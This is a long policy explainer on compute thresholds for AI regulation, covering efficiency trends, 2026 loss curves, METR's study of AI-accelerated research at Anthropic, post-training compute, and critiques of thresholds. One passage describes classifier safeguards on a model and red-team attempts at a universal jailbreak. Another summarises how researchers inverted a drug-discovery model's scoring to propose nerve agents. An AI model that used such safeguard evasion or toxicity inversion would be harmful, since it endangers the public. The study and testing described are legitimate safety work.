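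*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, most of them given as halving times. For the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The table converts the estimates to yearly gains.

| Performance held fixed | Efficiency gain a year | Published interval | Source |
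|---|---|---|---|
| Language model pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Accuracy at labelling images in the ImageNet collection | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Score on a PhD-level science test, inferred from the falling price of running open-weight models | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
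| Score on a combined scale of many tests | From 4–5× to 20×, depending on the method | Wide | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* |

Estimates based on single tests or on loss cluster around threefold a year. The combined scale gives higher figures, probably in part because it includes gains from post-training, which the pretraining estimate leaves out.

Policy papers usually quote the pretraining estimate as a round number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold a year, while Bengio and colleagues give a range of two- to sixfold. The uncertainty compounds, as it does for compute growth, so over five years the low end of that range gives a 32-fold gain and the high end almost 7,800-fold.

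A single yearly rate also makes progress look steadier than it was. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports small-scale experiments with old and new training methods. Ho and colleagues' rate implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over a decade, but at 10^16 FLOP the experiments suggest that the gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over the same period. New methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. At the compute levels of 2023, 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from one change, the move from older LSTM networks to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from rebalancing model size and the amount of training text.

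A threefold yearly gain is an average over a few large steps. Nobody can be sure when another step as large as the Transformer will come, or rule out a larger one.

### Better data and better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of training text and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They could not compare losses, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training text.

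At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the six years, and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. These gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from new data while using an old recipe. If the gains multiply, efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year, less than the usual threefold estimate.

The experiments used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute at the EU's threshold, and Patel and Han give reasons why the result may not hold for larger training runs. A small model has little capacity, so removing poor text from its training data helps it a lot, while a large model can absorb much mediocre text and still benefit from it. Better model designs also keep very large training runs from failing, which an efficiency figure doesn't measure. A design that lets a developer use a hundred times more chips might show almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP. Patel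 and Han also did not study synthetic data, text that AI models generate for training, although they say the leading developers use it widely.

The finding matters to a regulator even if the figures of 12 and 3.7 are wrong at larger scale. A developer that improves its training text gets a better model from the same number of operations, so the compute total it reports does not change.

### Effective compute

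Effective compute, which Amodei roughly described to the Senate in 2023, is a simple product:

Effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain since the base year

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. After three years, the largest training run would use 125 times as many operations as the largest run at the start, but it would match a run 3,375 times as large using the original methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as its main input to AI development because it tracks progress better than raw FLOP.

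Efficiency gains can also bring a model under a fixed legal threshold without reducing its performance. Suppose a developer needs 10^26 FLOP to train a model to a given level of performance. If efficiency triples each year, reaching that level three years later takes 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the American threshold of 10^26 and the European one of 10^25. The compute needed would have dropped below 10^25 after about two years and one month.

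The date depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency improves 1.8 times a year, the low end of the interval for language models, the developer would still need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, so the EU's presumption would still apply. If it improves 6.3 times a year, the high end, the developer would need only 4 × 10^23 FLOP, not much more than GPT-3 took in 2020.

Effective compute treats an efficiency gain as the same at every scale, which the experiments at 10^16 and 10^19 FLOP give reason to doubt. Bengio and colleagues point out that new algorithms sometimes give models abilities that earlier models lacked. Effective compute can't account for these well, since there is no earlier model with the same ability to use as a baseline.

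### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for base models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He said the company had considered that competitors would be able to see from the figures where it stood.

Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the series, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI had measured 13 models on the same held-out text from its own code. METR left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit put the breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

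These log-perplexity rates convert to percentage changes in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

Under the scaling law, steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more slowly over time, so a sevenfold speed-up is surprising. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing fivefold a year before February 2026, it would have had to grow about 90,000-fold a year afterwards to make the loss fall seven times as fast, which is plainly impossible. But if OpenAI's pretraining had almost stood still before 2026, with effective compute growing only 20% a year, growth of a little under fourfold a year would be enough.

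The published series can't show which of these happened, because OpenAI plotted loss against time. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the x-axis.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, did better, but OpenAI's later models that year improved mainly through post-training. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and made several larger runs in quick succession with chips it already had. On this account, the trend broke because a delay ended, and the slow trend before the break was unusual.

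The delay may also have left OpenAI with a backlog of unused research. According to gw, Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. Efficiency would then have jumped at the same time as compute. gw does not claim to have proved either point, but thinks METR should have treated this ordinary explanation as the default.

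Some of the break may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI says the held-out text is small. Ord also objects that OpenAI tested its models on code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov's estimates hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code, which counts against that objection. But he tested open-weight models, so his results can't rule out a problem with OpenAI's small sample.

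The measurements may also be distorted because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, models from GPT-4o onward would look worse than they were, and loss would seem to have fallen more slowly before 2026 than it did. That could inflate the sevenfold ratio, but it couldn't produce a break in February 2026, nearly two years after the change.

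AI may also have sped up the research by writing code and running experiments. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so even he expects the largest effect to come after the break. More data may show whether this explanation or gw's fits better. If OpenAI was catching up after a delay, the fall should slow once it has used up its spare chips and stored-up research. If AI is making researchers faster, the fall should continue or get steeper. The internal model that METR left out of its fit has a lower loss than any released model, which is consistent with both explanations for now.

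The capability index shows no such break. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR suggested a possible reason on 5 December, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the long reasoning they write before answering. An improved base model may therefore predict text much better without gaining as much on tests where models reason at length. METR described this as a hypothesis in a note that was reviewed less than its usual reports.

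On 4 December, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

### What sped up Anthropic's models

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

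The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

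METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The finding on compute concerns only the change in pace. Anthropic's compute is still growing severalfold a year, which probably contributes a good deal to how fast its models improve.

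Outsiders can't check most of this. METR said Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. The public case depends heavily on the index, which also fits other explanations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written under a pseudonym, points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's scores sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

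METR saw internal measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist could not, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in early 2026 followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Still, a delayed gain from reinforcement learning and a gain from AI assistance could both be part of the explanation, and neither requires training compute to have grown faster.

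AP (2026) summarised METR's result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR said the link between scores on those tasks and wider abilities was uncertain.

### What the compute trend implied for 2026

At the end of 2025, someone using the compute trend and the scaling law could have forecast that compute would grow fivefold over the following year, cutting the reducible loss by about 8%. Adding a threefold gain in efficiency would have brought the cut to about 13%. In absolute terms, the loss would have fallen slightly less each year than the year before. This forecast would have missed both the break in OpenAI's loss and the doubling of Anthropic's pace.

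A forecast of test scores would already have been wrong before then. With the same yearly growth in compute, the capability index would gain about 12 points in the two years to September 2026 at the rate before reasoning models, and about 28 at the newer rate.

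## The compute that the training figure leaves out

Test scores have risen faster since late 2024 largely because developers found ways to improve models with little or no additional training compute. They used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and trained small models on the outputs of larger ones. They also let finished models work longer on each answer and gave them tools.

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI wrote with policy writers at Google DeepMind. The pretraining figure was therefore close to the total, and models with higher figures were usually better. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments still relied on this assumption while the big AI companies were turning to reasoning models.

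### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

To train a model to reason, a developer gives it problems with checkable answers, such as math contest questions. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and a program checks them. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model more often uses the methods that led to correct answers.

The joint article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of PhD-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the scores were 50% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers think the scores would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pretraining instead.

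Some of that gain came from inference, because o1-high also does much more computation on each question. DeepSeek's tests of R1-Zero during training show the effect of training more directly. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. The compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, so it increases by a fifth in about six weeks. Inference also contributed to R1-Zero's gain, because models trained this way learn to write longer answers.

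OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, released in that order, have almost the same pretraining loss (0.902 to 0.904). According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Epoch AI's own index puts o3 at 147.) Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had a lower loss than the other three OpenAI models, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its abilities but no maximum.

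### The balance in 2026

The joint article estimated that the compute developers used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers thought it might soon make up most of the training compute of frontier models. That growth rate couldn't last long. If reinforcement learning starts with a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and another makes reinforcement learning ten times as large. After that, a developer can only keep up the pace by multiplying its whole training budget.

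Figures from 2026 for the compute used in reinforcement learning vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that language models use, accounts for one family of models from start to finish. It reports about 1.4 million hours of chip time for reinforcement learning, or 17% of the total, excluding the generation of training data. At the other extreme, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that it used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026).

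*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a fitted formula to estimate the best share of a fixed compute budget to use for reinforcement learning. That share was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. It may keep rising in larger models, but GPT-3 had more than 250 times as many parameters as the 680-million-parameter model, so the formula is weak evidence about frontier models.

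None of these figures comes from the developers of the strongest models, so nobody outside those companies knows how they split compute between pretraining and post-training. Both stages appear to be growing. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that the cost of complete frontier post-training was quickly putting it out of most researchers' reach, much as had happened with pretraining by early 2023. OpenAI has got past its pretraining delay, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

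Reinforcement learning's share of chip time also overstates how much it adds to a legal compute total, because laws count operations. Chips spend most of that stage generating attempts, which uses their arithmetic circuits less fully than pretraining does. In a study of developers' spending, Epoch AI assumed that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of those ranges, reinforcement learning that takes 17% of the chip time accounts for about 9% of the operations.

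### Compute spent on other models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" by training on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train the small and medium Llama 4 models.

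The compute behind a distilled model includes training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce the student's training material. Regulators usually count only the student's training. If DistilBERT's ratio of student to teacher training compute held for today's largest models, a developer could use a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP to make a student with 9 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. That is a big assumption, because DistilBERT was a small model built for much simpler tasks.

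Developers also train models on text that other models write. For phi-4, a Microsoft model, generating this synthetic data with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The joint article calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The compute for other uses of models is harder to count. The developer of Kimi K2 had models create practice environments for it, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Some developers use models to filter training text or add worked steps to mathematics problems.

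Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, a developer can train a reward model to score the main model's attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. To train a reward model, a developer may have to generate millions of responses. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers found no regulatory count that included this compute.

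All these methods improve the final model, but nobody knows how much each operation contributes. A FLOP spent on a good reward model might be worth many FLOP of pretraining, or very few. An unweighted sum counts every FLOP equally, so adding the missing compute would make the total more complete but not necessarily a better predictor of capability.

### Gains after training ends

A reasoning model's score depends partly on how long it runs. Lambert reproduces two of OpenAI's charts from 2024, in which o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rises with the compute used to train it and with the compute used to answer. The user or the company running the model can change the compute used to answer each question.

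Researchers disagree about how far inference can replace further training. In a reply to Toby Ord, Epoch AI agreed that more inference is often a more efficient use of compute than more reinforcement learning when a model can solve a task by working long enough. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that it could not have done with any amount of inference. Ord stresses that developers pay for inference again with every use. Epoch AI answers that the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls quickly, so the expense may not last.

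Tools improve performance further. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, databases and other programs, which makes it a much better programmer than the model alone. In the joint article's comparison, o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, though its training compute was the same. Other companies can also build tools around a model, so it may become more useful months after its developer reported a compute total to a regulator.

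### When the better model uses less compute

OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the drop with illustrative costs. Suppose OpenAI had spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give about the same performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could then do more post-training and beat GPT-4.5 while still spending less than $202 million.

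OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But that would have taken more experiments, training data and time, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, which would have let it avoid a new pretraining run.

A training figure covers the final run but not the experiments before it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final training run used less.

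GPT-5 scored 150 on the capabilities index, higher than any earlier model, but someone who treated compute as a measure of progress would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it. OpenAI had scaled up pretraining about a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, or roughly a hundredfold per generation, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the next step at about 10^27 FLOP. On a chart of OpenAI's models by compute, GPT-5 looks like a step backwards, which fitted headlines at the time announcing that scaling was dead.

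An industry-wide trend line fitted to the largest models would not show the fall, because it continues through other companies' models when the best model is a smaller one. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied compute by about 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best-performing models in that period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Some of the models that kept the trend going, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their competitors.

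In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to close this gap by using more compute than GPT-4.5. The sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but OpenAI has not published GPT-6's total compute.

### One model under three counting rules

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. It also uses 2 × 10^25 to generate training text with its own larger model, and 5 × 10^24 on a reward model. Training the larger model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows which of these amounts each legal rule includes.

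| Compute | FLOP | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating training text | 2 × 10^25 | No | Not named | Yes |
| Reward model | 5 × 10^24 | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Training the larger model | 3 × 10^26 | Not named | Not named | Not named |
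| **Total of the "Yes" rows** | | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| **Threshold** | | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |

The model's total is 9 × 10^25 under the two American rules, just short of their threshold. Under the EU's rule the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which would exceed the American threshold. If a court decided that generating the text was part of the training run under SB 53, the California total would match the EU's. Counting only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler advise, would give 7 × 10^25.

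The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so this model exceeds it on any of these counts. The choice of rule would matter in Europe for a model that used a tenth of the compute. Its total would be 9 × 10^24 without the synthetic text and 1.1 × 10^25 with it, so a developer that forgot to count the text would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report.

Adding every row gives about 4.2 × 10^26, nearly five times the American total. This includes the 3 × 10^26 from training the larger model, so a developer that used that model to help train ten small ones would count the same compute ten times. Epoch AI has asked whether a small model's total should include the larger model's training, and none of these laws specifies whether it should.

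### Whom to examine

Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers still think regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine. They expect the strongest models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute.

The claim that the largest users of compute make the strongest models has held up well for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's largest users of AI compute, and their models lead the capability rankings. The claim has held up less well for individual models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that this total includes post-training. If Anthropic counts compute the way SB 53 does, those models are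 not frontier models under California law.

Anthropic may still have trained larger models. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, replied to backslashN that the disclosure doesn't rule out that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, the company's most capable models, used more compute. A developer falls under the July version of the FRONTIER Act if even one of its models is above the threshold. A threshold can therefore identify the right company even when most of the models it sells fall below it.

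The count is less useful for finding companies that follow the leaders. These companies can get much of the ability with a fraction of the compute by training on a leading model's outputs and using published methods. backslashN worries that small, unmonitored projects may already be close to training dangerous models. Nesov thinks training one still takes a lot of compute. He guesses that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Fable 5 and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On those guesses, a company with the new methods would need about 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, to match Fable 5. Any further gain in efficiency would let it match Fable 5 while staying below the threshold.

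## Why a compute figure does not measure risk

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if Nesov's guess is right. Anthropic released them together in June 2026, with different safeguards and for different users, so they carry different risks despite having the same training compute.

### One model, two levels of risk

Capability is what a model can do when somebody tests it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both depend on much besides the model. For deliberate misuse, a rough formula is:

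Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

A more capable model mainly raises the chance that an attempt to cause harm succeeds, and only if it has improved at something harmful. The number of attempts depends on who can use the model, what they want, and which requests the safeguards block. The target's defences affect both the chance of success and the damage. Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt one hack with a model and 2% succeed, for a total of 20 successful attacks. A better model raises the success rate to 6%, but its safeguards stop all but 100 of the criminals, so only six attacks succeed.

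Anyone can use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers check the requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's offensive hacking tests, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests. Separately, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way past the safeguards, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

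Mythos 5 has no such block on hacking requests, but Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. If they use it to fix flaws before criminals find them, it may lower the overall risk despite having fewer safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the hacking ones. The same training run therefore has at least three versions with different risks.

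Theft is an exception. A thief who copied the model's weights would not have to run Anthropic's classifiers, so stolen weights would be equally dangerous whichever version they came from. Protecting weights is one of the few duties that depend mostly on the model itself, so a compute threshold suits rules about protecting weights better than rules about use.

The risk of accidents also depends on where people use a model. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the language model developer Cohere, contrasts a model that searches a historical database with a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Greater capability can reduce the risk of accidents, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes. But people also rely on it more, and Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger.

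### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, wrote the best-known critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

On a public ranking of open models, the average score of the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Llama 3 8B is about 1/22 the size of Falcon 180B, but its training used about a fifth as much compute, because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. That works out to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B.

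Hooker also argued that nobody could predict which dangerous abilities would appear at which scale. Scaling laws forecast loss, often from fewer than 100 models, but a regulator needs forecasts of particular abilities. She found that no policy justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. She contrasted these thresholds with medical ones such as low birth weight, which work because the distribution of babies' weights hardly changes from year to year.

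Her remaining points would hold even if compute predicted ability perfectly. Two models can have the same FLOP figure when one has had safety training and the other none. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, grow with model size, but they appear in models far below the thresholds.

Heim and Koessler replied in a revision of their paper that August. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. But they argued that Hooker had misdescribed the regulations, which use thresholds mostly to trigger reporting and testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the same two-stage system after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It argued that without a threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which would hurt startups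 most.

Defenders of compute thresholds who treat them only as a first filter agree with critics that compute does not measure risk and that regulators need other evidence before restricting a model. Hooker would even keep compute as one part of an index of risk. Much of her critique therefore applies only to laws that don't require that other evidence.

The two sides still disagree about models that a compute filter misses. Testing can clear harmless models above the threshold, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below it that nobody has to test. Heim and Koessler expected such gaps to stay modest because they thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. The difference in capability between GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining loss, shows that this expectation has not held up, so the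 evidence since 2024 favours Hooker on this point.

Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds also disagreed about which harms matter most, and a better measure of compute would not settle that. Hooker wanted regulators to pay more attention to models already in use, while the defenders wanted early warning of catastrophic abilities that no model yet had.

### The threshold for biological models

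Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. Developers had to report these models at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

The order did not explain why it set a lower threshold for biological models. The likely reason is its concern about non-experts making biological weapons, which appears in the annotated copy of the order from CNAS (2023), a security think tank. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools need about one-hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded them all. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* notes that the lower threshold meant closer oversight of biological models than of general ones.

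Setting a lower threshold for biological tools did not solve the problem. Heim and Koessler doubted that any compute threshold suited these specialised tools, because there is little research on their scaling laws and the quality of the data matters more. A lower threshold would also cover many more developers. At their estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, 10^23 would cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

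The word "primarily" left a loophole. Hooker pointed out that a developer could keep biological sequences below half of the training data and face only the general threshold.

General models have since become good at biology. Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful for designing gene therapies, but they could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although they had not been trained for the task. This weakens the assumption that the models to watch in biology are those trained mostly on biological sequences. It doesn't show that general models have overtaken specialised ones across biology, because Anthropic ran the test itself and used the simplest trait to predict.

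Since Trump revoked the executive order, US policy has put more emphasis on screening DNA purchases, a safeguard outside the model. Someone who designs a dangerous sequence still has to obtain the DNA, usually from a company that synthesizes it. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes a plan to require federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Good screening would lower the risk from every biological model, regardless of its training compute.

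### False alarms and misses

A threshold works like a screening test, and it can go wrong by flagging a harmless model or by passing a dangerous one.

Hooker gives xTrimoPGLM, a large protein model, as an example of a false alarm. Citing Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, she reports that it exceeded the biological threshold about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. GPT-4 may be another example. It exceeds the EU's threshold, but Transformer judged in 2024 that asking such models about bioweapons yielded little more than a Google search would. The EU's idea of systemic risk is broader than bioweapons, so GPT-4 would be a false alarm only for that danger.

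Her examples of misses are weaker. One is Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on scientific material in 2022. It took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is over the biological threshold, but most of its training data was not biological sequences, so only the general threshold would have applied. Another is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that researchers tuned on protein tasks. Both can work with biological sequences, but that alone doesn't make them dangerous. If xTrimoPGLM poses no evident extra risk, it is hard to argue that Galactica does. These examples show that a model can fall outside the biological category, but not that a dangerous one did.

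A drug-discovery model called MegaSyn is a better example. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that, when researchers changed the model's scoring to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their target in less than six hours on an in-house server. These included the nerve agent VX and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them, and making them would have taken skill and ingredients that are hard to get. But the software had a plainly dangerous ability and ran on a tiny fraction of the compute used for a frontier model. It also worked with small molecules, not biological sequences, so the order's lower threshold would not have applied.

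Raising a compute threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. If five of the 165 were dangerous, the other 160 would be false alarms. That might be acceptable if developers only had to notify a regulator and run some tests, since missing one of the five could do far more harm. It would be hard to defend if every model needed a licence. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend higher thresholds for stricter duties.

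A compute threshold low enough to cover MegaSyn would also cover thousands of ordinary models, so it would be impractical. Controls on chemical ingredients address the danger of chemical weapons more directly.

### What experts thought

The largest survey on these questions ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024 and is reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). It was a joint project of the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts, and the rest were AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 people.

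| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to judge whether risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should be based on capabilities | 1.13 |
| Some thresholds should be based on risk | 1.07 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
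| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts agreed that compute alone should not settle the matter, which both Hooker and her critics accept. Of all 98 statements, they disagreed most on whether any thresholds should be based on compute. They supported using compute as a filter more than having compute thresholds at all, which is odd because a filter is a compute threshold. Some may have read the filter question as asking what such thresholds should do if they exist.

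Respondents from companies leaned slightly against the filter, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. The comparison may rest on very few people, because all the averages Schuett and colleagues report for this kind of comparison are consistent with groups of 12 and 33 people, far fewer than the 166 who took part.

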